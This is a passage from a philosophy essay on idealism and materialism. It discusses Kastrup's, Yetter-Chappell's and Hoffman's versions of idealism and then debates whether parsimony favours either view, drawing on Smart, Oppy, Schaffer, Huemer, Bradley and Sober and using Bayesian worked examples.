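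Kastrup's descriptions also conflict. In 2018 he wrote that different alters are different subjects, but in 2020 he said that there was only ever one subject and that the others are illusory. If there are several subjects, the constitution problem remains. If there is only one, the cosmic mind must be under the illusion of being merely the woman and, at the same time, of being merely the gardener.

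Goff also asks how cosmic thoughts give rise to the colours and sounds we perceive. Kastrup (2020), in *Further reply to Philip Goff*, says we could in principle deduce a perception of warmth and whiteness from, for example, peaceful feelings of kindness. Elsewhere he argues that evolution favoured perceptions that represent the surrounding thoughts in a compressed code. That may explain why it would be useful for perceptions to differ from thoughts, but it doesn't explain how to deduce whiteness from kindness. If nobody can do that, Kastrup has an explanatory gap much like the one he finds in materialism.

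### Yetter-Chappell's tapestry

Helen Yetter-Chappell starts with Berkeley's God and removes everything that isn't needed to keep an unseen tree in existence. She drops God's beliefs, desires and will, but keeps his sensory experiences and the relations that unify them. This leaves the vast unified experience that she describes in *The view from everywhere* and compares to a tapestry.

Yetter-Chappell's *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds* uses a daffodil as its main example. The flower looks yellow to her, would look purple to someone with inverted colour vision, and shows ultraviolet stripes to a bee. She sees no reason to favour one of these appearances, so she says they all belong to the flower, whether or not anyone is looking. To avoid saying that the daffodil is both yellow all over and purple all over, she ties each colour to a perspective,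 so that the flower is yellow from one and purple from another. Bundles of such experiences make up the threads of the tapestry. The threads form a world through the same relations that organise our own experience, such as the one that binds a flower's colour to its shape.

One worry is that idealism must explain why all these appearances change together. When lightning strikes a tree, the human view of it, the bee's view and the view through a microscope all have to change in step. Yetter-Chappell replies that lifting one thread of a tapestry lifts the adjoining threads too. Likewise, when you imagine a line dividing a blue circle, you don't have to divide the blue and the circle separately. This works for the blue and the circle because they occupy the same place in one experience. It is less clear that it works across perspectives, since nothing in how a tree looks to a person seems to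 settle how it must look to a bee. She admits that more needs to be said, and suggests higher-order laws as an alternative.

Yetter-Chappell uses laws of nature to connect human minds to the tapestry, much as a dualist uses them to connect minds to brains, rather than trying to make minds out of the tapestry. When the woman hallucinates a leaf, these laws produce a new green. When she looks at a real leaf, they instead make her mind overlap with the tapestry, so the leaf's green is unified both with her thoughts and with the rest of the world. But her thoughts can't be unified with the rest of the world, or she would experience everything, so Yetter-Chappell has to deny that unity is transitive. Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne have both argued that it is.

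If she is right, people are in direct contact with a world that really is coloured. She thinks no materialist can say this, because a material flower can't be part of a mind. She concedes that her view doesn't refute the sceptic, and that the contact occurs only after a process involving light, eyes and nerves.

Yetter-Chappell avoids the argument from conceivability by making human minds fundamental, but she then faces the dualist's problem with causation. She says that the tapestry's small-scale parts give rise to its large-scale ones by law, so molecules produce the green of the leaf. If the molecules also account for everything that happens next, the green has no effect, and it is a coincidence that the woman calls the leaf green. The blog post *Helen interviewed on Idealism* (2021) reports that Yetter-Chappell gave idealism only about a 30% chance of being true.

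### Hoffman's conscious agents

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman came to idealism through research on vision. He compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue and rectangular although the file is neither, and the icon is useful partly because it hides the circuitry. Hoffman thinks that evolution has given us such an interface, and that trees, brains and even space and time are like icons. He also claims that only conscious agents lie behind the interface, a view he calls conscious realism.

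The evidence for the interface comes from evolutionary games. In "Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions" (2010), Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman simulated animals competing for territories with different quantities of resources. One type saw the exact quantities. Another saw only coarse categories, such as above or below a certain amount, but needed less time and energy and could therefore choose first. The researchers calculated the average payoffs and let the more successful type spread through the population. Accurate perception did well in some conditions, but it could die out when gathering information took a lot of time and energy, or when the rival's categories tracked payoffs instead of quantities.

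In later simulations, agents searched a grid whose squares held from 0 to 10 units of a resource, and they saw each square as either red or green. Payoffs were highest for middling quantities, as with salt or water, where too little or too much can kill. The payoffs for 0 to 10 units were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. The agents' genes determined which quantities looked red and which looked green. After hundreds of generations, the agents saw middling amounts as one colour and both extremes as the other.

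Suppose all quantities are equally common. If the first agent sees green for 3 to 7 units and red for any other quantity, green squares are worth 8 points on average and red squares about 1.3. If the second agent sees red for 0 to 5 units and green for 6 to 10, so that its colours follow the true order, red squares average about 4.8 points and green squares 3.8. The second agent can learn more about the quantity from its colours, but they are almost useless for deciding what to eat.

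Prakash and colleagues generalised this in "Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" (2021). They proved that if an animal has *n* possible perceptions, and all payoff functions are equally likely, a strategy tuned to payoffs strictly beats one tuned to truth with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). For *n* = 100, that is about 98%.

But real payoff functions aren't a random sample of all possible ones, and an animal rarely has just one. Salt that is harmful today may be essential after a long run. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues simulated agents with changing goals and found that accurate perception gave them an advantage, because the same information about quantities could serve many purposes. So Hoffman's games establish the important result that natural selection doesn't *guarantee* accurate perception, but not that it nearly always favours inaccurate perception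 in animals like us.

Critics also say that the argument undermines itself. We believe in evolution because of fossils, genes and the behaviour of animals, which we know about through perception. If perception gives us no true information about the world behind it, we have no reason to believe that organisms ever competed for resources there. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract logic of selection, which applies to anything that varies, reproduces and competes, and that his theorem concerns perception, not mathematics. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that selection shaped *our* perceptions, because the evidence for that comes from fossils and genes. He could say that he assumes the standard theory only to show that it defeats itself. But anyone persuaded by this should doubt the theory, and would then lose Hoffman's reason for thinking that perception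 misleads us.

Even if perception does hide reality, the hidden reality needn't be conscious. To describe a conscious world, Hoffman and Chetan Prakash defined a conscious agent in "Objects of Consciousness" (2014). An agent consists mainly of a set of possible experiences, a set of possible actions and three probabilistic rules. The rules govern how the world affects the agent's experiences, how the agent chooses actions based on them, and how those actions affect the world. In their model, the world consists of other agents, and two interacting agents together satisfy the definition of a single agent.

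This doesn't solve the combination problem, because the definition is purely structural. A thermostat satisfies it if you count its temperature readings as experiences. If two agents together satisfy it, we can describe the pair in the same mathematical terms, just as we could describe James's twelve men as one system, but it doesn't follow that the pair has an experience of its own. Chalmers adds that it isn't clear how big Hoffman's agents are. If they are all roughly on the scale of people and animals, too little exists to explain what happens in the rest of the universe. If there are also agents for every particle, or one for the whole cosmos, Hoffman can explain much more, but he then has to say how those agents are related to us.

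## Which view is simpler?

Materialists have not explained how brains give rise to experience, and idealists have not explained how minds like ours fit into a world made of experience. Both sides appeal to Ockham's razor. J. J. C. Smart used it in the 1950s to argue that sensations are brain processes, and Bernardo Kastrup uses it to argue that only mind exists. Each argument can look convincing on its own because Smart and Kastrup count different things when they judge which view is simpler.

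### What to count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, how much a theory posits, from elegance, how few and how concise its basic principles are. Improving one often means sacrificing some of the other. When astronomers found planets straying from their predicted orbits, they posited another planet, Neptune, rather than complicate the laws of motion. Phenomenalists make the opposite trade. They do without the oak behind our experiences but must accept many more basic facts.

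Parsimony can mean having fewer individual things or fewer kinds of thing. Philosophers usually mean kinds, and by that measure Descartes's dualism, with two, is less parsimonious than materialism, with one. But the number of kinds depends on how we divide things up. We could count experience as one kind, or as many, because a toothache has so little in common with the smell of coffee. Some new kinds also seem to need much more justification than others, as a new kind of matter does compared with a new sub-species of spider.

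We can also count a theory's primitive concepts, the ones it uses without defining them. Finocchiaro (2020), in *A Puzzle About Parsimony*, points out that many metaphysicians want fewer kinds of thing and fewer *kinds* of primitive concept, but don't care how many concepts of each kind they use. Their reason is that we can define "overlaps" using "is a part of", or the other way round, and it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them describes how the world really is. But Finocchiaro argues that their position is unstable, because getting rid of a kind of thing means getting rid of the predicate for it.

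His example is the view that there are no composite objects, only simple particles. Applied to an oak, the ordinary statement

∃*x* Oak(*x*)

becomes

∃*xx* ArrangedOakwise(*xx*),

where the doubled variable stands for many particles taken together. Composite objects have gone, but the theory now needs a way of talking about many things at once, and Finocchiaro shows that some sentences need a still more complicated device. Phenomenalists are in a similar position. They can do without material oaks only if they help themselves to the notion of what someone *would* experience.

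With this many measures, one theory will rarely beat another on all of them. But if the second theory posits everything the first does and something more, we can fairly safely call the first more parsimonious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, competing theories are seldom related like this, since each usually posits something the other doesn't.

### Smart's danglers

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) expected science to explain everything about human beings in physical terms. Sensations would be the one exception if they were something over and above the brain, and he found that "frankly unbelievable". He called such sensations "nomological danglers", a term borrowed from Herbert Feigl, because linking them to the physical world would take special laws unconnected to the rest of science.

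Smart thought these laws would be very odd. He was sure that physicists would discover new basic laws, as they had when they went beyond Newton's mechanics to electromagnetism. But he expected such laws to relate simple things, such as particles. A basic law about the sensation of green would have to relate it to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, and no basic law known to science is like that.

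If the sensation *is* the brain process, no law is needed to correlate them, because they are the same thing. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but can't correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself.

Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces experiences that have no effects. He compared the choice to one geologists faced in the nineteenth century. The naturalist Philip Gosse held that God created the earth about 4000 BC, complete with eroded cliffs and fossils in the right layers of rock. No evidence could refute this view, but Gosse had to accept millions of facts without explanation. One was the shape of pterodactyl bones, which other geologists could explain by the animals' ancestry. Smart thought that dualists have to take their laws on trust in the same way.

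The comparison is good, but it shows that Smart's argument is really about how much a theory leaves unexplained, rather than how many things it posits. Gosse's world contains less than the geologists' world, since no pterodactyl ever lived in it, but it is worse because so much in it has no explanation. Phenomenalism has the same fault, since it posits few things but leaves a vast number of facts unexplained.

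Dualists can reply that the laws may be less odd than Smart feared. Perhaps a single general law ties experience to some simple feature of physical systems, and the laws about neurons follow from it. Nobody has yet found such a law or ruled it out.

Dualists can also ask whether materialism is really simpler. To say which brain process each sensation is, a materialist needs a list about as long as the dualist's list of laws. If the identities are true, the list adds nothing to the world, since each line gives two names for one thing. But if Chalmers is right that these identities would be brute necessities, they look a lot like the dualist's laws. Smart's own conclusion that parsimony decides the matter assumes that there are no good philosophical arguments for dualism and that both views fit the facts. So someone who finds the zombie argument convincing shouldn't be persuaded by Smart's.

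Smart was arguing against dualists, but idealists can have danglers too, such as the laws Yetter-Chappell uses to connect human minds to the rest of the world. Idealists avoid such laws only if they can explain our minds as made of the same mental ingredients as everything else.

### One kind of property, and a familiar one

Chalmers gives the most careful statement of what idealists gain. He calls a form of panpsychism "pure" if all its fundamental properties are mental, and "impure" if only some are. Chalmers finds three advantages in purity:

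- Unity: there is one kind of fundamental property, whereas the impure view is a sort of property dualism.
- Comprehensibility: we might in principle be able to grasp what the fundamental properties are like, since we have experiences ourselves.
- Interaction: it is arguably easier to explain how one mental thing affects another than how mental and non-mental things do, especially within a single cosmic mind.

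These are good reasons to prefer idealism to dualism or to a mixed panpsychism, but much weaker reasons to prefer it to materialism. Materialists also have one kind of fundamental property, so they have no interaction between two kinds to explain either. Of these reasons, only comprehensibility favors idealism over materialism, and it isn't obviously a form of simplicity. A world made of something familiar needn't contain less than one made of something unfamiliar. Chalmers also suspects that a cosmic mind's experiences would be quite unlike ours, which would limit the familiarity.

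Kastrup claims that his idealism is simpler than materialism. Beshara Magazine reports him as saying that he needs only one "ontological primitive", mind, while physicalists need two, mind and matter. Taken literally, this describes dualists. Physicalists think that minds arise from matter, so matter is their only primitive. Kastrup may be right that they can't explain how this happens, but that wouldn't mean they need a second primitive.

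Kastrup makes a better argument in *Conflating Abstraction with Empirical Observation* (2018), a paper about what he calls epistemic cost. He starts from the claim that we know mind directly but only infer matter. We posit a material world, he says, to explain three things: experience goes along with brain activity, we all seem to share one world, and we can't change that world just by wishing. We then give matter properties such as charge, which nobody perceives, to explain how it behaves. Each step takes us further from what we are sure of, so each is justified only if we can't explain our observations without it. If idealists can explain all three observations using mind alone, we shouldn't posit a material world.

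To support this, Kastrup compares materialism to some thinkers' view that the universe consists of pure information, with no matter or mind to carry it. Most people find that view absurd, because information is something we abstract from things that already exist. Kastrup thinks materialists make the same mistake when they try to explain mind using matter, which he takes to be something that minds abstract from experience.

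In a reply published with the paper, the philosopher Itay Shani objects that Kastrup confuses the concept of matter with matter itself. We form the concept by abstracting from experience, but it doesn't follow that matter depends on anyone's mind. Moore and Russell had made much the same complaint about Berkeley. Shani adds that if matter were just an abstraction of mind, materialism would already be false, and there would be no point in asking whether it is simpler than idealism.

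Shani's objection defeats the analogy, but not the whole argument. We know our own experiences more directly than we know electrons, and other things equal, it seems reasonable to explain the world using a kind of thing we already know about. But the woman in the park knows her own experience of the oak, and she would have to infer Kastrup's cosmic mind just as she would have to infer matter. Kastrup can say that he is extending a known kind of thing while materialists invent a new one. That is a real difference, though a smaller one than the difference between observing and inferring. He also grants that his argument establishes idealism only if idealists can account for everything that materialists can.

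Kastrup's idealism needs more than the claim that everything is mental. In *The Universe in Consciousness*, he gives cosmic consciousness an inherent disposition to excite itself, and he treats experiences as patterns of that excitation, as a dance is a pattern in a dancer's movements. He expects to keep the mathematics of physics unchanged, so he has as many physical laws as anyone else. He also needs parts of the cosmic mind to dissociate wherever there is a living organism. If this dissociation doesn't follow from the other laws, it requires a further basic law that applies only to things at least as complicated as an amoeba, which is the sort of law Smart found incredible.

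### Oppy's comparison

Graham Oppy argues in *Against Idealism* that materialists, whom he calls "naturalists", do better than idealists on some counts and at least as well on all the others. He compares one version of each view. His naturalist believes that only the natural universe exists, and identifies consciousness with neural processes. His idealist believes in a supernatural mind that represents the universe's whole history, and in a separate mind for each conscious organism. The supernatural mind sends the other minds their perceptions, and they send back their behaviour.

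Both agree that there are sofas, planets and conscious organisms. Oppy then compares what else they need:

1. *Things.* The naturalist has sofas, planets, organisms and so on. The idealist has all of these, plus a supernatural mind, a mind for each organism, and perhaps the contents of those minds.
2. *Concepts.* Both need the concepts that describe the universe. The idealist also needs concepts for minds and their contents, and a second kind of causation by which minds pass information to each other.
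3. *Laws.* Both need the laws of the universe. The idealist also needs laws for the minds.

Oppy concludes that, on each of these three counts, the idealist has all the naturalist's commitments and more. If he is right, this is the safe case described above, and there is no need to decide which measure matters most.

Oppy thinks the idealist's extra commitments don't explain more, which might have made them worth having. The naturalist has to accept the universe's initial state and laws without explanation, while the idealist has to accept those of the supernatural mind, along with its initial contents. The naturalist can use evolution and upbringing to explain why people can reason or write poetry. The idealist has to add an assumption for each ability, that the supernatural mind intended people to have it.

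### Does Oppy count things twice?

Oppy's idealist thinks that a sofa consists in the contents of minds. If the sofa is those contents, then listing both counts one thing twice. When Oppy lists the naturalist's commitments, he takes care not to list a woman's experience of green in addition to the process in her brain, because the naturalist thinks they are the same. He should treat the idealist the same way. Oppy's "perhaps" suggests that he sees the problem with listing the contents separately, but he doesn't say how much of his case depends on them.

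Kastrup's claim that physicalists need two primitives has the same fault in reverse. He counts minds as a second primitive, but physicalists think minds are nothing over and above matter. Counting what a theory explains among its basic assumptions would make any theory look extravagant.

If a grounded thing is distinct from what grounds it, then a sofa and the mental contents that ground it are two things, and the question is whether the sofa should count against the idealist. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2015 that it shouldn't. He proposed replacing Ockham's razor with what he called the Laser, on which we should avoid multiplying *fundamental* things without necessity but can have as many derived things as we like. In *The Razor and the Laser*, Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reject Schaffer's arguments for the Laser but find behind it the deep insight that a theory's commitments may not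 all count against it.

Schaffer's main example is about two imaginary physicists. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that 10 types of string make up all of Esther's particles. Feng's theory is clearly better. But if we count every type, Feng's theory has 110 and Esther's has 100, so the Razor favours Esther's. If we count only fundamental types, Feng's theory has 10 and Esther's has 100, so the Razor favours Feng's.

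Baron and Tallant, in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity* (2018), reply that Feng's theory is also deeper and more unified, which is enough to explain why we prefer it. They also argue that scientists do count derived things. In the 1950s, biologists wanted to know why regions separated by natural barriers usually have different species, and why there are exceptions, such as Madeira, which shares 40% of its native species with North Africa despite the 400 miles of sea between them. Léon Croizat proposed an explanation in which continents move. Other biologists criticised him for positing something new, although nobody thinks tectonic plates are fundamental.

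Their other example is Amedeo Avogadro's work on gases. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, so each oxygen molecule must split in half. Avogadro assumed that the molecule contained two atoms. Four or eight lighter atoms would have fitted the results equally well, but two seems the right choice, even though atoms aren't fundamental either.

The gas example is the stronger of the two, since the plates turned out to exist. A defender of the Laser could say that extra derived things usually bring extra fundamental ones with them, and that the fundamental ones are what really count against a theory. Baron and Tallant answer that the scientists weren't thinking about what is fundamental. They seem right about the scientists, but that doesn't settle what *should* count when two theories agree about every atom and tectonic plate and disagree only about what those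 things consist in, as materialists and idealists usually do.

The choice between the Laser and the Razor matters a lot for Oppy's argument. Under the Laser, which applies only to fundamental entities, the idealist's sofas and planets don't count against idealism. The idealist's list contains minds and their contents, and the naturalist's contains whatever is physically basic. Neither list includes the other, so Oppy can no longer rely on the safe case, in which one does. Under the Razor, he can count both sofas and mental contents against the idealist if they are distinct. But then he must also count both experiences and brain processes against any materialist who says that experiences are grounded in brain processes without being identical to them.

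Even if we count each thing once, Oppy is right that his idealist's theory is more complicated than his naturalist's. The supernatural mind has to develop its representation in line with physics, which requires rules at least as complicated as the laws of physics. It also needs rules for turning parts of that representation into each person's perceptions.

### Idealism without a supernatural mind

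Oppy has his idealist posit a supernatural mind because he doubts that idealists can otherwise explain why human experiences agree. That is a fair criticism of phenomenalists. But micro-idealists explain the agreement by a world of tiny minds that behave as particles do, and cosmic idealists explain it by a mind that *is* the universe.

Berkeley's God and the supernatural mind Oppy describes both contain a picture of the universe. The laws of physics describe the experiences of a cosmic mind of the kind Chalmers discusses, so his version has no second universe, and it needs only one set of laws and one kind of causation. If human minds are aspects of the cosmic mind, they also don't need a separate channel for receiving perceptions. This kind of idealism therefore avoids most of the extra commitments that Oppy finds in idealism.

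Oppy says he has shown at most that one kind of naturalism is better than one kind of idealism. He accepts that some other kind of idealism might be better than every kind of naturalism. He also admits that a fuller statement of either view could change the result, and that his argument fails if idealism does better on even one count. He assumes that we should choose between such views entirely by weighing their theoretical virtues, which not everyone accepts.

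### The count

The table below applies the different measures to the simplest form of each of five views. The materialist identifies experiences with brain processes, the dualist believes in two kinds of property but not in souls, and the cosmic mind has no thoughts or feelings beyond those that make up the physical world. If a view identifies two things on the list with each other, they count as one.

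| View | Everything, including derived things | Fundamental things | Fundamental kinds | Primitive concepts | Basic laws and unexplained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | The physical universe | Particles, or the universe as a whole | 1 | Those of physics | Laws of physics and an initial state |
| Dualism | The physical universe and experiences | As for materialism | 2 | Those of physics, plus experience | As for materialism, plus laws linking brains to experiences |
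| Berkeley's view | The same world as ideas, plus God and minds like ours | God and minds like ours | 1, or 2 if ideas are a separate kind from minds | Mind, idea and will | God's rules for nature and for what each mind perceives |
| Phenomenalism | The same world as possible experiences, plus minds like ours | Minds like ours | 1 | Experience, and what someone *would* experience | A vast number of separate facts about possible experiences |
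| Cosmic idealism | The universe, which is a mind | One mind | 1 | Experience, and relations that give it the structure of physics | Laws of physics as laws of experience, and an initial state |

Phenomenalism's rank changes the most depending on what we count. It does very well on the number of fundamental things, since there are far fewer conscious creatures than particles, and it ties for first on the number of kinds. But it comes last by a long way on unexplained facts, the measure on which Smart, and nearly every scientist, would reject Gosse's theory.

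Berkeley's view posits almost as few fundamental things as phenomenalism, adding only God. If God's goodness explains why he chose these laws and not others, the view leaves very few facts unexplained. Otherwise, it leaves at least as many unexplained as Oppy's idealist does.

Dualism posits one more kind of thing than materialism and needs extra laws, so it does worse than materialism on most measures and better on none. This is the only comparison in the table where the choice of measure makes little difference. It explains why opponents of dualism so often appeal to Occam's razor, and why dualists have to argue that materialism leaves something out.

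Materialism and cosmic idealism are much harder to rank by simplicity. Cosmic idealism seems to have fewer fundamental things, with one mind rather than roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. But a materialist can also say that the whole universe is the only fundamental thing and that particles are derived from it. Schaffer himself has argued that the whole is fundamental, and his claim doesn't require the universe to be mental. Both views then have one fundamental thing, one kind of thing and the same equations.

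Counting basic concepts doesn't clearly show which view is simpler. Cosmic idealists can replace mass and charge with the same number of experiential qualities, but they also need a mental account of distance and causal powers. Without one, they have to add both as further primitives. Measuring each theory by the length of a computer program that produces its predictions wouldn't help either, because both theories use the same equations.

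The tie also depends on two entries that nobody has yet justified. Materialists can leave out laws linking brains to experiences only if experiences are brain processes. Cosmic idealists can leave out laws linking the cosmic mind to ours only if their account of how it makes up our minds succeeds. If the materialist's identity fails, the materialist's row becomes the same as the dualist's. If the cosmic idealist's account fails, human minds become fundamental too, and cosmic idealism becomes about as complicated as Berkeley's view. We can't use the razor to settle whether either will fail, since neither question is about how many things there are.

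## Is a simpler metaphysical theory more likely to be true?

If materialists or idealists could show that their view is simpler, they would still have to explain why simplicity is a reason to believe it. A simple theory may be easier to use and nicer to think about, but still be false. In some scientific cases the simpler hypothesis is clearly more probable, but philosophers disagree about whether the reasons it is more probable in those cases also apply in metaphysics.

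### Why simplicity can be evidence

Michael Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, gives an everyday example of preferring the simpler explanation. You are at home when your lamp and your computer, the only electrical devices you have on, shut off at the same time. Either there was a power failure, or the bulb burned out and the computer crashed. Most people would think the power failure more likely, and it involves one cause instead of two.

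Probability explains why. Suppose you know only that both devices went off at some point in a six-hour evening, and you then learn that they went off in the same minute. A power failure would make this certain. If there were two unrelated faults, each equally likely to happen in any of the 360 minutes, the probability that they happened in the same minute is 1/360. Let *S* be the simple hypothesis, *C* the complex one and *E* the evidence, and write P(*E*|*S*) for the probability of *E* if *S* is true. Bayes' theorem gives

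P(*S*|*E*) / P(*C*|*E*) = [P(*S*) / P(*C*)] × [P(*E*|*S*) / P(*E*|*C*)].

P(*S*) and P(*C*) are the hypotheses' prior probabilities, their probabilities before the evidence came in. If these were equal, the power failure is now 360 times as probable as the two faults. Even if the two faults had started out ten times as probable, the power failure would now be 36 times as probable.

The two-fault hypothesis loses because it is so flexible that it would have fitted almost any pair of times, so it gains little from fitting the actual ones. Similarly, you can draw a parabola through or very close to any three points, but a straight line fits only if the points line up. Positing more things usually adds flexibility too. Urbain Le Verrier could adjust the mass and orbit of one unseen planet to explain the odd orbit of Uranus. With 83 unseen planets, he would have had 166 such quantities to adjust.

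Huemer calls this the likelihood account. He changes the example to show that simplicity matters only when it brings a more precise prediction. Suppose you leave the bulb and the computer on, go away for six months and return to find both off. If the power is out for a total of four hours during those months, the chance of returning during an outage is about 1 in 1,100. If each device had a 1 in 10 chance of failing while you were away, the chance that both failed is 1 in 100. Two faults are now the better explanation, and Huemer thinks it would be arbitrary to count the simplicity of the outage explanation in its favor.

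### Counting the possible theories

Huemer discusses three other accounts of why simplicity matters in science, and argues that none of the four supports materialism over dualism.

On the empiricist account, simplicity is probably a mark of truth because scientists prefer simple theories and have been very successful at finding truths. Huemer points out that this argument may be circular if we think scientific theories are true because their truth is the simplest explanation of their accurate predictions. The argument also doesn't carry over easily to philosophy, where there is far less agreement and no comparable record of accurate prediction.

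The boundary asymmetry account starts from the fact that any phenomenon has a simplest theory but no most complex one, because you can always add something. The probabilities of all the degrees of complexity have to add up to 1, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. This makes sense for planets, since an astronomer could posit one new planet, or two, or three, without end. But materialism and dualism are two of the four main answers to how mental and physical states are related, along with idealism and neutral monism, and Huemer thinks they aren't steps in a series like this.

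According to the numerousness account, complex theories outnumber simple ones, so each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability. Suppose the truth is as likely to be simple as complex, and there are three simple theories and five complex ones. Each simple theory then has a probability of 1/6 and each complex theory 1/10. Huemer objects that the same method could count against materialism. Three of the four answers to the mind-body problem are monist, meaning that they posit one basic kind of thing, and only one is dualist. If monism and dualism each get 1/2, materialism gets only 1/6 because it shares monism's half with two other theories. Huemer doesn't recommend these numbers, because he thinks any way of sorting the theories is too arbitrary to establish how probable they are.

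In *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, Darren Bradley (2017) replies that Huemer has counted only the theories that philosophers now take seriously. Prior probabilities should cover everything that might have been true, including basic biological or chemical substances, angels and Greek gods. With four possible kinds of substance, there are four monist theories and six dualist ones, so if monism and dualism are equally probable, each monist theory has a probability of 1/8 and each dualist theory 1/12. The theories also form a series after all, from one kind of substance to two, to three, and so on.

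Darren Bradley seems right that Huemer's list is too short. But the advantage of a monist theory over a dualist one then depends on the number of possible kinds, *n*, which nobody knows how to find. There are *n* monist theories and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dualist ones, so each monist theory is (*n* − 1)/2 times as probable as each dualist theory. There is no advantage if *n* is 3 and a tenfold advantage if *n* is 21. It is hard to believe that our confidence that pain is a brain process should depend on whether angels and Greek gods count as one kind or two.

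Neither Huemer nor Darren Bradley applies this to the choice between materialism and idealism, but their lists imply that the two views are equally probable. Both are monist, so each gets a probability of 1/6 on Huemer's count and 1/8 on Bradley's. The boundary asymmetry account could still help to choose between forms of idealism. Someone who posits one cosmic mind could have posited more than one, which is some reason to prefer one, but it gives materialists no reason to prefer a theory with no cosmic mind.

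### Does materialism predict which experience goes with which brain state?

The likelihood account would favour materialism if materialism made sharper predictions than its rivals. Suppose there are only three brain states and three experiences: seeing green, having a toothache and smelling coffee. If each brain state goes with a different experience, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to pair them. A theory that correctly specifies the pairing in advance gives the observed pairing a probability of 1. A theory that makes all six equally likely gives it a probability of 1/6. If the two theories were equally probable beforehand, the first now has a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

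Materialism doesn't seem more rigid than dualism in this example. Huemer argues that materialists can adjust their assumptions about which brain state is which experience, just as dualists can adjust their laws. Researchers had to ask people what they were experiencing to learn which brain state was the smell of coffee and which was a toothache, since nobody had worked this out from the brain's anatomy. Materialism by itself therefore also gives each pairing a probability of 1/6.

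A materialist could write the observed pairing into the theory. This raises the probability of the evidence to 1, but the new theory is one of six equally probable versions of materialism, so it starts with a sixth of materialism's prior probability. The gain and the loss cancel out. A dualist can write the pairing into the theory as laws, with the same result.

Materialists who think that we have to discover which brain process pain is, as we discovered that water is H₂O, can't also say that their theory predicted the answer. Materialists who find zombies inconceivable have a better claim to the factor of six. If a toothache is just whatever state makes people wince and hold their jaws, then the effects of the three brain states determine which one is the toothache. But these materialists earn the factor only if an account of what experiences do leaves nothing out, and dualists deny that.

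Darren Bradley defends materialism differently. He thinks the important evidence is that experiences are correlated with brain states *at all*, not which experience goes with which state. Suppose that, on some form of dualism, no laws link brain states to experiences, so a brain state is equally likely to come with any of the three experiences each time it occurs. If it occurs ten times, the probability that it comes with the same experience every time is (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 19,683. Materialists who identify each type of experience with a type of brain state expect the experience to be the same every time.

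A perfect correlation between experiences and brain states is strong evidence against lawless dualism, but most dualists think that laws tie experiences to brain states, so they expect the correlation too. If half of dualism's prior probability belongs to lawful versions and half to lawless ones, a perfect correlation only about doubles the odds of materialism over dualism. Further correlations would add almost nothing, because the lawless versions would already have almost no probability left.

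The argument from causal closure is similar. Huemer says that scientists haven't yet found a complete physical explanation of human behaviour, and that if they found a gap, materialists could always posit an unknown physical cause. Darren Bradley replies that materialism only has to make apparent closure more probable than dualism does. He seems right, since some dualists expect gaps and no materialist does. But, as he accepts, evidence of closure also supports the kinds of dualism that are compatible with it, such as epiphenomenalism.

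Darren Bradley also concedes that the likelihood argument doesn't apply to theories that agree about the evidence. He has other debates in mind, but the concession matters for idealism because cosmic idealists can accept causal closure, the correlation between experience and brain activity, and the same equations as materialists. If the two theories give every observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so no observation can change their relative probability, which depends entirely on their priors.

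Phenomenalism does much worse. Suppose each of ten positions around a lawn could offer a view of an oak or of bare grass. If a single thing, material or an idea in God's mind, settles all ten views, they must agree. If the views are ten separate facts, each with an even chance of going either way, the probability that they all agree is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. This quantifies the explanatory objection. Phenomenalists could add a law that the views must agree, but they would then have to show that this law was initially as probable as an oak. Berkeley's God could have given us experiences in any order, so Berkeley faces a milder version of the same problem unless a good God would be likely to choose an orderly one.

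### Sober's doubts

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, thinks that parsimony is never valuable in itself. *Parsimony in philosophy* (Sober, 2015) discusses the thesis that we should judge philosophical theories by the same criteria as scientific ones. According to Joel Velasco's review of *Ockham's Razors*, the book that contains this chapter, Sober finds two ways in which parsimony can matter in science. A simpler theory can have a higher likelihood, meaning that it makes the observed data more probable. A simpler model can also predict new data more accurately, because a model with many adjustable quantities often fits the accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. Sober thinks a philosopher's argument from parsimony has no force if neither of these reasons applies to it.

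Sober thinks that the parsimony argument for identifying mind and brain fits best with the second of these, which concerns accurate prediction, not truth. He wrote in 2009 that if another treatment of the argument connects it with truth, "I do not know what that treatment is". Brie Gertler, who quotes this in *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* (2019), argues that materialism doesn't clearly have an advantage in prediction either.

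Gertler uses an example of Sober's in which someone presses a button marked "pain" or "no pain" while a monitor shows whether their C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, are firing. There are four possible results. Many materialists think that pain can also consist in other physical states, so they exclude only the result in which the C-fibres fire without pain. If this seemed to happen, they would blame a faulty measurement. A dualist who believes in a law that firing C-fibres always bring pain excludes the same result. The two theories therefore have the same number of adjustable quantities and do equally well on this measure. Only a dualist who lets pain vary freely does worse. An idealist who expects the same correlation would also do as well as the materialist.

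Sober also considers Hans Reichenbach's argument for an external world, which resembles the argument from the lamp and the computer. Our experiences are correlated, and one common cause would explain this better than many coincidences. Sober replies that the common cause might be something in our own minds, or, even if we can rule that out, a mind like Berkeley's God. Velasco adds that parsimony supports each side in one respect, since solipsists posit fewer things but people who believe in an external world have a more unified account of their experience.

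### Can we trust the razor only in science?

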